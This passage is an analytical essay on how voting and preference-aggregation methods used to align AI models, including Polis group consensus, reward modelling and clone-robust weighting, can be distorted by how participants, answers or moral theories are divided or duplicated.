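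To reach the cut-off, a statement needed the agreement of about 85% of each group if both agreed equally, or at least 72.3% of one group if the other agreed unanimously. The larger group could not have passed a statement by itself, so the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule isn't quite right. But the two-group score could miss a minority that the algorithm hadn't identified. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants reject a statement that everyone else accepts. If they are spread evenly across both groups, 90% of each group agrees and the statement scores 0.81, which is above the cut-off. If the algorithm put those 100 people in a third group, the score would be close to zero.

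The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining to answer more often.

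These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the models were comparable to Claude Instant 1.2, which newer systems overtook long ago. Huang and colleagues also didn't directly measure how well the public model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle. We also don't know how dividing the participants differently would have changed the model, because the researchers trained on only one public constitution.

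### How Polis finds the groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Polis*. The software begins with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty because hardly anyone votes on every statement. In Collective Constitutional AI, 1,002 people and 275 statements would make 275,550 cells, so the 38,252 votes could have filled at most 14% of them. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement and leaves out anyone who voted fewer than seven times.

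Polis then turns the table into a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. Filling the gaps with averages pulls people with few votes towards the centre of the map. To correct for this, it moves each participant outwards by a factor of √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the participant voted on. Someone who voted on 34 of 275 statements would end up about 2.8 times as far from the centre as before the correction.

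Polis uses k-means clustering to find groups on the map. The algorithm starts with k points as centres and assigns each participant to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, then repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. To save computation, Polis first forms 100 small clusters, then tries combining them into two, three, four or five groups. It calculates a silhouette coefficient for each option, which is higher when people are close to their own group and far from the others. Polis picks the number of groups with the highest coefficient, but it changes the number on display only after a new one has scored highest four times in a row.

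Finally, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement. If N members of group g voted on statement c, and A of them agreed, the estimate is

P(g, c) = (A + 1) / (N + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 make the estimate 1/2 when nobody in the group has voted, as The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains. With k groups, group-aware consensus is

P(1, c) × P(2, c) × … × P(k, c).

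Small and colleagues chose a product because it is highest when all groups tend to agree, which helps protect against a "tyranny of the majority".

In 2015, organisers in Taiwan used Polis to consult the public about Uber. After moderation, they had 98 statements and 1,238 participants, whom Polis divided into supporters and opponents of the company. Anyone who had followed the dispute would have recognised these groups. Members of the two groups agreed on several points, such as the importance of liability insurance for drivers. But the two dimensions of Polis's map accounted for only 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes. The map left out nearly 72% of the variation, so people who were close together on it could still have disagreed about a great deal.

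### Dividing a group in two

The product depends on how many groups there are. Suppose Polis finds two groups. In the first group, 90% agree with a divisive statement, compared with 50% in the second, while 70% of each group agree with a compromise statement. The next table shows how the statements' scores change if someone splits either group into two clones with the same agreement rates.

| Groups | Divisive statement | Compromise | Winner |
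|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Compromise |
| Three, with the first group divided | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 | Divisive statement |
| Three, with the second group divided | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 | Compromise |

Splitting the first group in two changes the winner, even though nobody has changed their vote. Each group contributes one factor to the product, whatever its size, so the two halves together have twice the weight of the original group.

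Polis is unlikely to produce exact clones, because k-means separates people by their position on the map. But an organiser who chose the groups in advance could easily produce near-clones, for example by dividing a large group into people born in odd and even years. Near-clones have almost the same effect as exact ones. Suppose 95% of one half of the first group and 85% of the other agree with the divisive statement, while 75% and 65% agree with the compromise. The divisive statement still wins, by 0.404 to 0.341.

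Adding groups also lowers the score of a statement that is equally popular in all of them. If 86% of every group agrees, the score is 0.74 with two groups, 0.64 with three and 0.47 with five. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the top 95 ideas instead of setting a fixed cut-off score, but their ranking could still have changed with the number of groups.

### Weighting groups by size

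An organiser can stop exact clones from changing the result by raising each group's agreement rate to the power of its share of the participants. This works because the clones' exponents then add up, as in the weighted Nash solution.

But this also gives small groups less protection. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) examines measures for finding statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree, and shows how strongly the unweighted product favours small groups. Suppose there are groups of 70 and 30 people, and 60 people approve of a statement. If 60% of each group approves, the product is 0.36. If 30 people in each group approve, which is 43% of the larger group and 100% of the smaller, the product is 0.43. For a given number of approvals, the product is highest when the same number of people in each group approves, even if most of the larger group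 is opposed.

If groups are weighted by size, a large group can win even when a small one strongly objects. Suppose one group has 90% of the participants and another has 10%. If 95% of the large group but only 10% of the small group agree with a divisive statement, that statement still beats a compromise that 75% of each group agree with.

| Rule | Divisive statement | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted product | 0.095 | 0.563 |
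| Product with population shares as exponents | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Weighted harmonic mean | 0.514 | 0.750 |
| Lowest agreement rate in any group | 0.100 | 0.750 |
| Overall agreement | 0.865 | 0.750 |

The compromise easily wins under the unweighted product, but narrowly loses once the exponents reflect population shares.

However, an organiser doesn't have to choose between protecting small groups and ignoring exact clones. The last four rules in the table belong to a family that Blair and colleagues recommend. If wᵢ is a group's share of the participants and aᵢ is its agreement rate, each rule has the form

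(w₁a₁^p + w₂a₂^p + … + wₖaₖ^p)^(1/p),

where p is at most 1. They define it for two groups, but it extends naturally to more. Overall agreement corresponds to p = 1 and the harmonic mean to p = −1. The product with population shares is the limit as p approaches 0, and the lowest agreement rate is the limit as p falls without bound. Exact clones change none of these rules, because their shares add up to the original share. The harmonic mean therefore ignores clones and still picks the compromise.

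When p is 1, it doesn't matter how an organiser divides people, because the score is the share of all participants who agree. When p is below 1, dividing a group into parts with different agreement rates lowers the score. The more strongly a rule protects small groups, the more it matters which ones the organiser recognises. If every participant were a separate group, one person's disagreement would reduce a statement's score to zero under all the rules in the table except overall agreement.

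### Protecting the worst-off group

The same choice arises when developers train a model directly on people's preferences between its answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard methods treat the people who compare answers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons together could therefore hide a small group's objections.

One alternative is to learn a separate reward model for each group, then train the language model to do as well as possible for the group with the lowest expected reward. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name MaxMin-RLHF, with a procedure that infers the groups from the preference data. If R_g(π) is group g's expected reward from a model π, the developer chooses π to maximise

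min(R₁(π), R₂(π), …, Rₖ(π)).

Exact clones do no harm here, just as duplicate theories did none under Lloyd's Position Maximin, because the lowest number stays the same.

But a finer division can reveal a new worst-off group. Suppose a developer is choosing between a blunt model and a cautious one. The first two rows of the next table show the average rewards of two groups, and the other two rows show the first group split in two.

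| Group | Blunt model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| First group as a whole | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Second group | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Four-fifths of the first group | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| The remaining fifth | 0.20 | 0.70 |

With two groups, the developer picks the blunt model, because its lowest reward is 0.60 and the cautious model's is 0.55. After dividing the first group, the developer picks the cautious model, because the blunt model's lowest reward falls to 0.20. This might be an improvement, since the people who dislike the blunt model were there all along. But the developer could keep dividing groups until the model had to satisfy whoever was hardest to please.

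The rule also requires rewards that can be compared between groups, and people's choices between answers don't provide them. In the standard statistical model that Halpern and colleagues describe, the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would leave the model's predictions of its choices unchanged but could make another group the worst off. The developer therefore has to set a zero point for each group, which raises the same problem as choosing a disagreement point for moral theories.

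### How stable the groups are

If the groups matter this much, we'd like the algorithm to find the same ones from the same votes. Gelauff tested this using data from 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 participants. When new votes arrive, Polis updates the previous map and groups, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which people voted and moderators acted.

Gelauff couldn't reproduce the reported groups from the exported data, which include only the final state. Recalculating the number of groups from the final votes, with the other settings unchanged, often gave a different result.

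| Number of groups | Reported by Polis | Recalculated from the final votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 conversations | 70 conversations |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

Both figures were available for 112 conversations and matched in 70. The recalculation found more groups in 33 conversations and fewer in nine. Chance doesn't seem to explain the differences, since changing the algorithm's random starting point almost never changed the result. Gelauff claims only that the recalculated numbers are different, not that they are better, and recommends that organisers do their own analysis once voting has closed.

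An extra group adds another factor to the consensus score, so the ranking of statements could have changed in many of those conversations. We can't tell from Gelauff's comparison how often it would have. If the same few statements were popular with everyone, their ranking might hardly depend on the groups. This could well be true of Collective Constitutional AI, where Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. The median statement there scored 0.70, close to the cut-off of 0.723, so a different grouping would probably have mattered most for the many statements near the cut-off.

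The number of groups Polis chooses is always at least two, so it looks for a division even among people who largely agree. An organiser therefore can't conclude from a two-group result that the public has two camps.

Which statements people see can also affect the groups. In conversations where organisers let most new statements through, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available to her. Polis's usual formula makes a statement with ten votes in favour 121 times as likely to appear next as an otherwise similar statement with ten votes against. But between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug made the two equally likely to appear. The same people could therefore have voted on different statements, and perhaps ended up in different groups, depending on when they took part.

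Grossi (2026) argues in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that principal component analysis wasn't designed for data as simple as votes for and against. K-means can also leave someone in a group whose centre is far from her own views, because it minimises distances across the population rather than for each person. Grossi suggests looking at fair clustering algorithms, some of which are designed to represent individuals better. These might produce more defensible groups, but designers would still have to choose a definition of fairness.

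The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, accepts in *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to detect opinion groups, and suggests that organisers could define them by people's responses to a few hand-picked statements. Its *Criticisms of the Methodology* adds that participants may see some of the results while they are still voting. Someone who sees herself on a map among people she likes might start voting more like them. The groups would then be partly a product of the software, even if the algorithm were perfectly stable.

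### Demographic groups or opinion groups

An organiser can avoid this instability by fixing the groups before anyone votes. Remesh, another platform for large discussions, usually does this. In peacebuilding work, the groups might be Israelis and Palestinians, and Remesh scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Nobody can change these groups by voting differently, and their members know which group they belong to. It makes sense to count two communities in conflict separately because a proposal that only one of them accepts is unlikely to work.

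Most consultations on AI have no such obvious division. The organiser could group people by age, gender, income, region, religion or another characteristic, and each choice gives some people a stronger voice than others. Members of a demographic group may disagree about AI as much with each other as with outsiders. If half of the people in every region want a chatbot to refuse political questions and half don't, grouping them by region will hide the main disagreement.

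Combining characteristics produces very small groups. Four age bands, two genders, four regions and five income bands make 160 groups, or about six people each in a sample of 1,002. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing with a statement, there is about a 92% chance that at least one group of six will have three or fewer members who agree. A rule based on the lowest approval rate would treat that group as a dissatisfied minority, even though its low approval arose by chance.

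Opinion groups at least reflect what people think about the question. They can also identify unexpected alliances, such as older rural and younger urban participants who share the same worries. But the same votes determine both the groups and how much each group likes a statement, so people can influence the result twice. Someone could vote insincerely on several statements to move into a group where her vote on another would matter more. False accounts might be even more effective. If 50 of them voted alike and the algorithm gave them their own group, their rejection of a statement would multiply its score by 1/52, reducing a score of 0.81 to below 0.02. If each group's population share were used as an exponent, 50 false accounts among 1,000 would have much less effect.

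Organisers could also let people choose who speaks for them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that stakeholders might elect representatives under a proportional system, or delegate their right to give feedback to someone they trust. People would then belong to groups they had chosen, which is not the case with demographic categories or clustering. But they could split into smaller groups to gain influence, as in bargaining between coalitions, unless each representative's weight depended on how many people she represented.

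Some public-input projects can produce a result without opinion groups. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible responses from its models. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and made some changes to the spec. When a company pools such rankings, it treats all participants as one group, and the largest nationality or age group in the sample may dominate. If it instead reports results by country, it has to decide whether a country with ten participants should count as much as one with 200.

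Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, set the groups' weights. The same council could also decide which groups to recognise, preferably before seeing the results. Otherwise, an organiser who had seen the votes could try several divisions and keep the one that favoured the principles she wanted.

Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample saw summaries of opinion produced by different methods. Participants felt better represented by the summaries from a computational social choice method than by those from Polis. This doesn't prove that Polis's opinion groups were the reason, since the methods differed in other ways too.

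### Using many divisions instead of one

Blair and colleagues think that any single division of the participants, whether made by an algorithm or an organiser, can miss important disagreements, so they propose using many. To score a statement, they go through the other statements and divide the participants each time into those who approve of that other statement and those who don't. They measure how well the statement being scored does across each division, then average the results.

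Under one of their measures, pairwise disagreement, a statement's score is proportional to the total disagreement among the people who approve of it. Each pair of approvers contributes the share of all the statements on which the two disagree. Suppose there are two camps, and on everything else people agree with their own camp and disagree with the other. Ignoring votes on the statement itself, if 30 people from each camp approve of it, there are 30 × 30 = 900 pairs of approvers who disagree. If 50 people from one camp and 10 from the other approve, there are only 500. The statement with balanced support gets the higher score, without anyone having to identify the camps.

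This removes the problem of splitting a group, because the formula contains no list of groups. Blair and colleagues also report that their measures are much more robust to missing votes than Polis's approach, in tests that included data from French presidential elections. This helps considerably when most votes are missing.

But the result now depends on the list of statements. If participants submit one statement about privacy and ten paraphrases of a statement about free speech, disagreement about free speech counts ten times in the average and disagreement about privacy counts once.

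## Duplicate answers in preference training

Repetition causes similar trouble when developers train a language model on people's comparisons between answers. The annotators are the claimants and the answers are the options, many of which may be paraphrases of one another. Adding a near-copy of one answer doesn't change who the claimants are, but it can change which answers the trained model is more likely to give.

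### How comparisons become a Borda count

A reward model gives each answer x a score r(x). Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers x to y is

e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

An answer that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of the time. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, adding a small penalty for large scores so that there is always a single best solution.

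If all the annotators had the same scores in mind, this method would find those scores, given enough comparisons. When annotators disagree, there may be no set of scores that fits. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the method then ranks answers as the Borda count would. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

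An equation from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, explains why. At the best-fitting scores, every answer x satisfies

actual win rate of x = c × r(x) + predicted win rate of x,

where c is a positive constant that depends on the penalty, and the predicted win rate comes from putting the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. Raising r(x) raises both terms on the right, in the same way for every answer. An answer with a higher actual win rate must therefore have a higher score.

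Win rates are better at showing how many people prefer an answer than how much it matters to them. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather read about things other than Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, but some poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

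The comparisons alone can't reveal the problem. Suppose everyone in one population picks answer B over answer A two-thirds of the time. In another population, half the people almost always pick B, and the other half pick it about a third of the time. The two populations produce the same data, although some people in the second may care a great deal about getting B. Procaccia and colleagues use a pair of populations like this to prove that no algorithm can reliably recover people's average reward without data on who made each comparison.

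Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons with direct preference optimisation. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that this also follows the Borda count, and that the result depends on how often each answer appears in the data. One example has two equally large groups and three answers. The first group values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4. When the third answer makes up 2% of the sample, training favours the second answer over the first, but at 4% it favours the first. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount.

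### A second answer about food

Procaccia and colleagues use an example with three answers to prove that near-copies can have the same effect. We can label the answers romance, art and food, after the topics of the Paris descriptions in an experiment they ran later. Of the annotators, 40% like romance best, then art, then food; 30% prefer food, then romance, then art; and 30% prefer art, then food, then romance. Each annotator picks her favourite over her second choice ten times out of eleven, and her second choice over her third equally often.

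The next table shows how often each answer wins. An answer wins half the time against itself or an exact copy.

| Answer | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Average | Average with a second food answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| Art | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| Food | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Romance has the highest average at first, but art overtakes it when someone adds a copy of the food answer, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed and neither food answer wins. Art usually beats food and romance usually loses to food, so counting the comparison with food twice helps art.

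### Independence of clones

Voting theorists have long known about this kind of problem. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary and then ran as an independent. He and the Republican nominee together received nearly 60% of the vote, but the Democrat won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and the Republican's 86,923.

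Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones in 1987. He defined a set of options as clones if no voter ranks any other option between two of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone, while the voters stay the same, never changes whether a given option outside the set wins or whether some member of the set wins.

Instant runoff and ranked pairs meet Tideman's condition, independence of clones, but the Borda count doesn't. A rule can meet this condition and still pick the wrong clone. In an example from Berker and colleagues, three voters rank four options in the order A₁A₂BC, two in the order A₂A₁BC, four in the order BCA₂A₁ and three in the order CA₂A₁B. A₁ and A₂ are clones. Instant runoff eliminates A₂, which the fewest voters rank first, then C, and elects A₁. But nine of the twelve voters prefer A₂ to A₁.

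A stricter property, composition consistency, rules this out. It requires the rule to give the same result as a two-stage vote, which first treats each set of clones as one option and then chooses among the clones in the winning set. Berker and colleagues found that most of the well-known rules that are independent of clones fail this test, though one variant of ranked pairs passes. They also describe an efficient way to make any rule that treats options alike pass the test. This could be useful when people vote on drafts of an organisation's guiding principles, where near-duplicates are easy to submit and the exact wording may matter.

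Both properties rely on Tideman's exact definition of clones. If even one voter in a million ranks another option between two paraphrases, the paraphrases no longer count as clones and the guarantee doesn't apply. Preference data is also noisy, and it consists of separate comparisons instead of full rankings.

### Counting similar answers for less

Procaccia and colleagues therefore define a version of the property for answers that are close but not identical. They represent each answer as a point in space, for example with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. An algorithm is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of answers and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the new answer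 a score within δ of its neighbour's.

This is stricter than Tideman's condition in one respect, because all the scores have to stay stable, not only the winner. It applies only when the win rates in the data match those in the population. In a small sample, a second version of an answer may add information about what people think of the first.

The standard algorithm fails, as the Paris example shows. A developer could merge exact duplicates before training, but this wouldn't help with answers that differ by a synonym. Procaccia and colleagues instead weight each answer by the fraction of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so an answer with many near neighbours gets less weight. They then multiply each comparison's contribution to the fit by the weights of its two answers.

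In their illustration, the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contains answers at three of the corners.

| Position of the answer | Weight | Weight after adding a near-copy of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The original and its near-copy have a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the original had alone. The new algorithm ranks answers by a weighted win rate, so if the two food answers in the Paris example shared the weight of one, romance would win again by 53% to 50%.

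Procaccia and colleagues prove that this algorithm is robust to approximate clones if every annotator's reward can change only by a limited amount over a given distance. That assumption seems reasonable for synonyms but less safe for a word like "not", which can reverse an answer's meaning while leaving most of the text the same.

In the experiment, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions of Paris and also played the annotators, with the same three kinds of taste in the same proportions as in the table of win rates. One dataset had 1,000 comparisons between descriptions focused on food, art or romance. A second dataset of the same size included "restaurants" as a fourth topic, so food in effect appeared twice. With the standard algorithm, the topic with the highest average reward switched from romance to art, as the arithmetic predicts. With the weighted algorithm, the average rewards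 for the three original topics hardly changed. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

The experiment used one question and simulated annotators whose tastes the researchers had chosen. They say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. They also had to choose a space of possible answers. They used a high-dimensional cube, and acknowledge that many points in it may not correspond to any reasonable answer. The weighted algorithm remained robust when they tried a narrower space.

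### Weights for benchmark tests

In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) criticise these weights for depending on an arbitrary choice of space and for treating near-copies unequally. In the square, the near-copy gets almost 16 times the weight of the original. This imbalance may do little harm when only the pair's total weight matters, but Berriaud and Wattenhofer want similar items to have similar weights.

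Berriaud and Wattenhofer's main application is to benchmarks that combine several tests of an AI model into one score. They treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates, so two tests of nearly the same skill give that skill extra influence. They point out that tests, unlike people, have no right to equal treatment. A designer can therefore give less weight to each of several similar tests, and keep adding tests without worrying that some overlap.

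The method draws a ball of fixed radius around each test. Each point inside at least one ball counts as one vote, split equally among the tests whose balls contain it. A test's weight is its share of all the votes. Suppose three tests lie on a line, the radius is 1, and the third test is far from the other two.

| Distance between the first two tests | Weight of each | Weight of the third |
|---|---|---|
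| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 48% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 or more | 33% | 33% |

The weights change smoothly as two duplicate tests become distinct, and nobody has to sort the tests into groups. The method can also handle a chain in which A is close to B and B to C, but A is not close to C. With the same radius and gaps of 1.5 between neighbours, B gets 30% of the weight, and A and C get 35% each.

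Berriaud and Wattenhofer had to give up one attractive requirement, that a cluster should divide its weight in the same way after someone copies one of its members. Suppose a cluster of two tests has half the total weight, so each test has 1/4. If someone copies the second test, the first could keep its 1/4 and the copies get 1/8 each. But if all three tests are very close together, there is little reason to treat the first differently, so each should get about 1/6. They chose to treat close neighbours alike, so adding a copy can change the weights of nearby tests but has almost no effect on distant ones.

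Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the designer to choose the radius and how to measure the distance between two tests. They suggest that their weights could also limit the influence of Sybil identities, but only once someone has detected those identities.

### The size of an option

The credence-weighted Borda rule for moral theories has the same weakness, as the trolley case showed. William MacAskill's remedy is to give each option a size, so that an option's score depends on the total size of the options ranked above and below it rather than their number.

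Christian Tarsney objects that there may be no natural way to choose the sizes. If they depend on physical features of the situation, morally irrelevant features can determine what an agent should do. Suppose doing nothing and pushing the man each have size 1, and flicking the switch has size m. Flicking the switch scores 50 points whatever m is, but doing nothing scores 20 × (m + 1), so doing nothing wins if m is above 1.5. If an agent measured an option's size by the number of ways to carry it out, installing a second switch that did the same thing would raise m from 1 to 2, and the agent might let five people die as a result.

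She could reply that two switches with the same effect are one option, so the size should stay at 1. But that reply relies on a judgement about which differences matter morally, and the theories she is unsure about may disagree on that. If she had promised to use only her left hand, for example, which hand she uses might matter under one theory.

Tarsney's alternative does not use sizes. It discards an option only if another beats it head to head and does at least as well against every other option. The remaining options form the uncovered set, and Berker and colleagues show that one version of this rule satisfies composition consistency. In the trolley case, 60% of the agent's credence favours doing nothing over each alternative, so doing nothing is the only option left however many ways there are to flick the switch, even though it means letting five people die. Tarsney thinks his rule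 mostly avoids MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's objection that rules of this kind can make extra support harmful.

### Distances between moral theories

Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method uses distance to weight benchmark tests, which are claimants, so distance can weight claimants as well as options. Moral theories, like tests, have no right to equal treatment (whether people with similar views may count for less is a separate question). But theories already have weights, and multiplying those by distance weights would be a mistake.

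Suppose Sophie gives 30% credence to each of her two forms of utilitarianism, which are almost identical, and 40% to non-consequentialism, which is far from both. Their distance weights are about 25%, 25% and 50%. If she multiplies each credence by its distance weight and rescales the results to sum to 1, utilitarianism's share drops from 60% to 43%, only because she distinguished two forms of it. Distance weights make more sense where claimants start with equal weights merely because they are on a list, as when a user of a moral parliament gives every worldview the same number of delegates.

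Distance could also help My Favourite Theory by letting similar theories pool their support. Suppose the similarity of two theories runs from 0 for complete rivals to 1 for exact clones. Each theory's score is its own credence plus the credence of every other theory multiplied by the similarity between the two, and the agent follows the theory with the highest score. Splitting a theory into exact clones then changes nothing, because each clone receives the full credence of the others. Tracy's 98 versions of prioritarianism would all score close to 98% if they were similar enough, and she would no longer follow a theory in which she has only 2% credence.

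The result depends heavily on the measure of similarity. If all distinct theories have a similarity of 0, the method is ordinary My Favourite Theory. If theories that agree about the present choice have a similarity of 1, and all other pairs 0, the agreeing theories are in effect merged, which usually gives My Favourite Option. Most reasonable measures would fall between these two.

One way to measure the distance between two theories is by how often they disagree, but this depends on which choices we count. Tracy can leave two people with 100 and 25 units of well-being, or with an equal amount each. The square-root theory prefers equality if the equal amount is above 56.25, the cube-root theory if it is above about 54.1, and utilitarianism if it is above 62.5. If we count equal amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100, the square-root theory disagrees with the cube-root theory, which is also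 prioritarian, in about 2% of choices and with utilitarianism in about 6%. If we count only amounts from 50 to 65, the figures are 14% and 42%. The wider range might make all three theories look like variants of one view, while the narrower range makes utilitarianism look like a rival. This way of measuring distance therefore requires a measure over choices, which raises Tarsney's objection again.

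If we compared the theories' explanations instead, as Seidel's substantive standard does, somebody would have to decide how much each difference in explanation counts.

A person making her own decisions sets the distances between moral theories herself. She knows what each theory recommends, so she could adjust the distances until she got the verdict she wanted. Choosing them before she faces a particular decision would help. A developer who measures distances between answers can also check them against annotators' choices, which can show that people react very differently to two supposedly similar answers. There is no comparable evidence about whether two moral theories are versions of one view.

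Even with a good measure of similarity, there would still be a boundary between variants and rivals. With pooled support, each of Sophie's two forms of utilitarianism scores 0.3 + 0.3s, where s is the similarity between them. Non-consequentialism scores 0.4 if it has no similarity to either. She kills the one if s is above 1/3 and refrains if it is below. But a tiny difference between the two forms has only a tiny effect on their scores. A one-in-a-million chance of a future disagreement halves utilitarianism's support under Gustafsson and Torpman's test, from 60% to 30%, whereas with pooling it might reduce that support only to 59.9%.

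## Which safeguards work for both theories and people

A person listing moral theories and an organiser registering participants can use many of the same safeguards, but a safeguard that solves the problem for theories may not work at all for people.

| Safeguard | What it assumes | For theories | For people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights that add up** | Someone fixes the total before any split | Works for exact clones if the credences are sound | Works for shareholdings and known members, not open sign-ups | Variants can still change the result |
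| **A fixed principle of individuation** | One boundary suits every case | Exact tests exist but separate almost everything | Works for human bodies, less well for firms and opinion groups | Tiny differences matter near the boundary |
| **Counting support for options** | Support adds across claimants | Works, since a split leaves each option's support unchanged | Works when a group divides, fails when someone adds names | Ignores how much is at stake and can produce cycles |
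| **A fixed budget per group** | The groups are known in advance | Works within a family of theories | Stops false names in one group from affecting the others' budgets | Someone has to draw the groups |
| **Discounting near-duplicates** | Similar entries deserve less weight | Useful only where theories start with equal weights | Penalises people for agreeing | Needs a measure of similarity |
| **Identity checks** | Each claimant can prove it is distinct | Nothing to check | Works best with one trusted issuer | Excludes some people and deters others |
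| **Rules that barely respond to numbers** | Numbers matter little | A theory with 1% credence can count as much as one with 40% | A lone dissenter can cancel a huge majority | Ignores real support |
| **Rerunning under several groupings** | Someone can list the plausible groupings | Works, since the agent can see her whole list | Works for opinion groups, not hidden false names | Gives no verdict when the groupings disagree |

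### A total that someone fixes first

Weights that add up are the best protection against exact clones, provided the parts of a split claimant share its original weight. Moral theories nearly always meet that condition, because credences in them can't sum to more than 1.

A head count has no such limit. Suppose 60 people support a proposal and 40 oppose it. If 25 of the opponents register a second time, the opponents win 65 to 60. Rescaling the votes to sum to 1 doesn't help, because the opponents still have 52% of the total, up from 40%. Counting support for options has the same problem, because it also adds up whatever weights it is given.

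Some collective decisions do start from a fixed total. A shareholder who divides her shares between two companies gets no extra votes, and a country's vote on a European standard doesn't grow when more of its companies take part. In these cases, additive weights protect the outcome from exact clones as well as they do for theories. They don't protect bargaining power, which can rise or fall when a shareholder divides her votes, depending on the quota.

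Bachmann and colleagues describe a standard of group fairness that also uses a fixed total. A group with x% of the stakeholders, after any weighting, should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions. If a group with 20% divides in half, each half has a claim to 10%, so the group gains nothing by splitting. When there are few decisions, however, rounding can make a split matter. Over ten decisions, the whole group has a claim to two. If it divides into four groups of 5%, each has a claim to half a decision, which a guarantee that rounds down reduces to zero.

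An organiser can also give each group a fixed number of votes. Suppose each region gets ten votes, which its participants share equally. If 100 real people take part in one region and someone adds 100 false names there, whoever added them controls five of that region's ten votes. This halves the real participants' influence but doesn't affect any other region's votes.

An agent can guard against partition dependence in a similar way, by deciding how much credence to give a whole family of theories before she divides the family.

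### One hypothesis or two people

Two exact copies of utilitarianism are the same hypothesis, so giving each copy the full credence would mistakenly double-count the probability that utilitarianism is true. But two people who agree about everything are still two people, and if an AI system harms both, compensating one does nothing for the other.

Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism overlooks it by applying to a whole society a way of choosing that makes sense for one person. Someone can reasonably accept pain at the dentist today to avoid worse pain next year because she gets the benefit herself, but hurting one person to spare another is harder to justify.

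An agent who combines moral theories is making trade-offs among her own beliefs. When Sophie decides against non-consequentialism, the person she kills is harmed, but the theory is not. So merging two theories or giving less weight to near-duplicates is not unfair, but doing the same to people is. Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method would give each of two people with identical views half as much weight as a third who disagreed with them completely, merely because the two agreed.

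Separateness supports giving two people the full weight each deserves even when they agree, but it doesn't by itself show that everyone should have an equal vote. Social choice theorists call a rule anonymous if the result stays the same when two people swap ballots. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that AI systems should always meet this condition, because a system may affect some stakeholders much more than others. They also point out that a developer could meet it by ignoring everybody.

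Conitzer and colleagues give another possible reason for unequal weights. Some evaluators may influence others, so their judgements aren't fully independent. Whether this justifies giving them less weight depends on what the developer is trying to find out.

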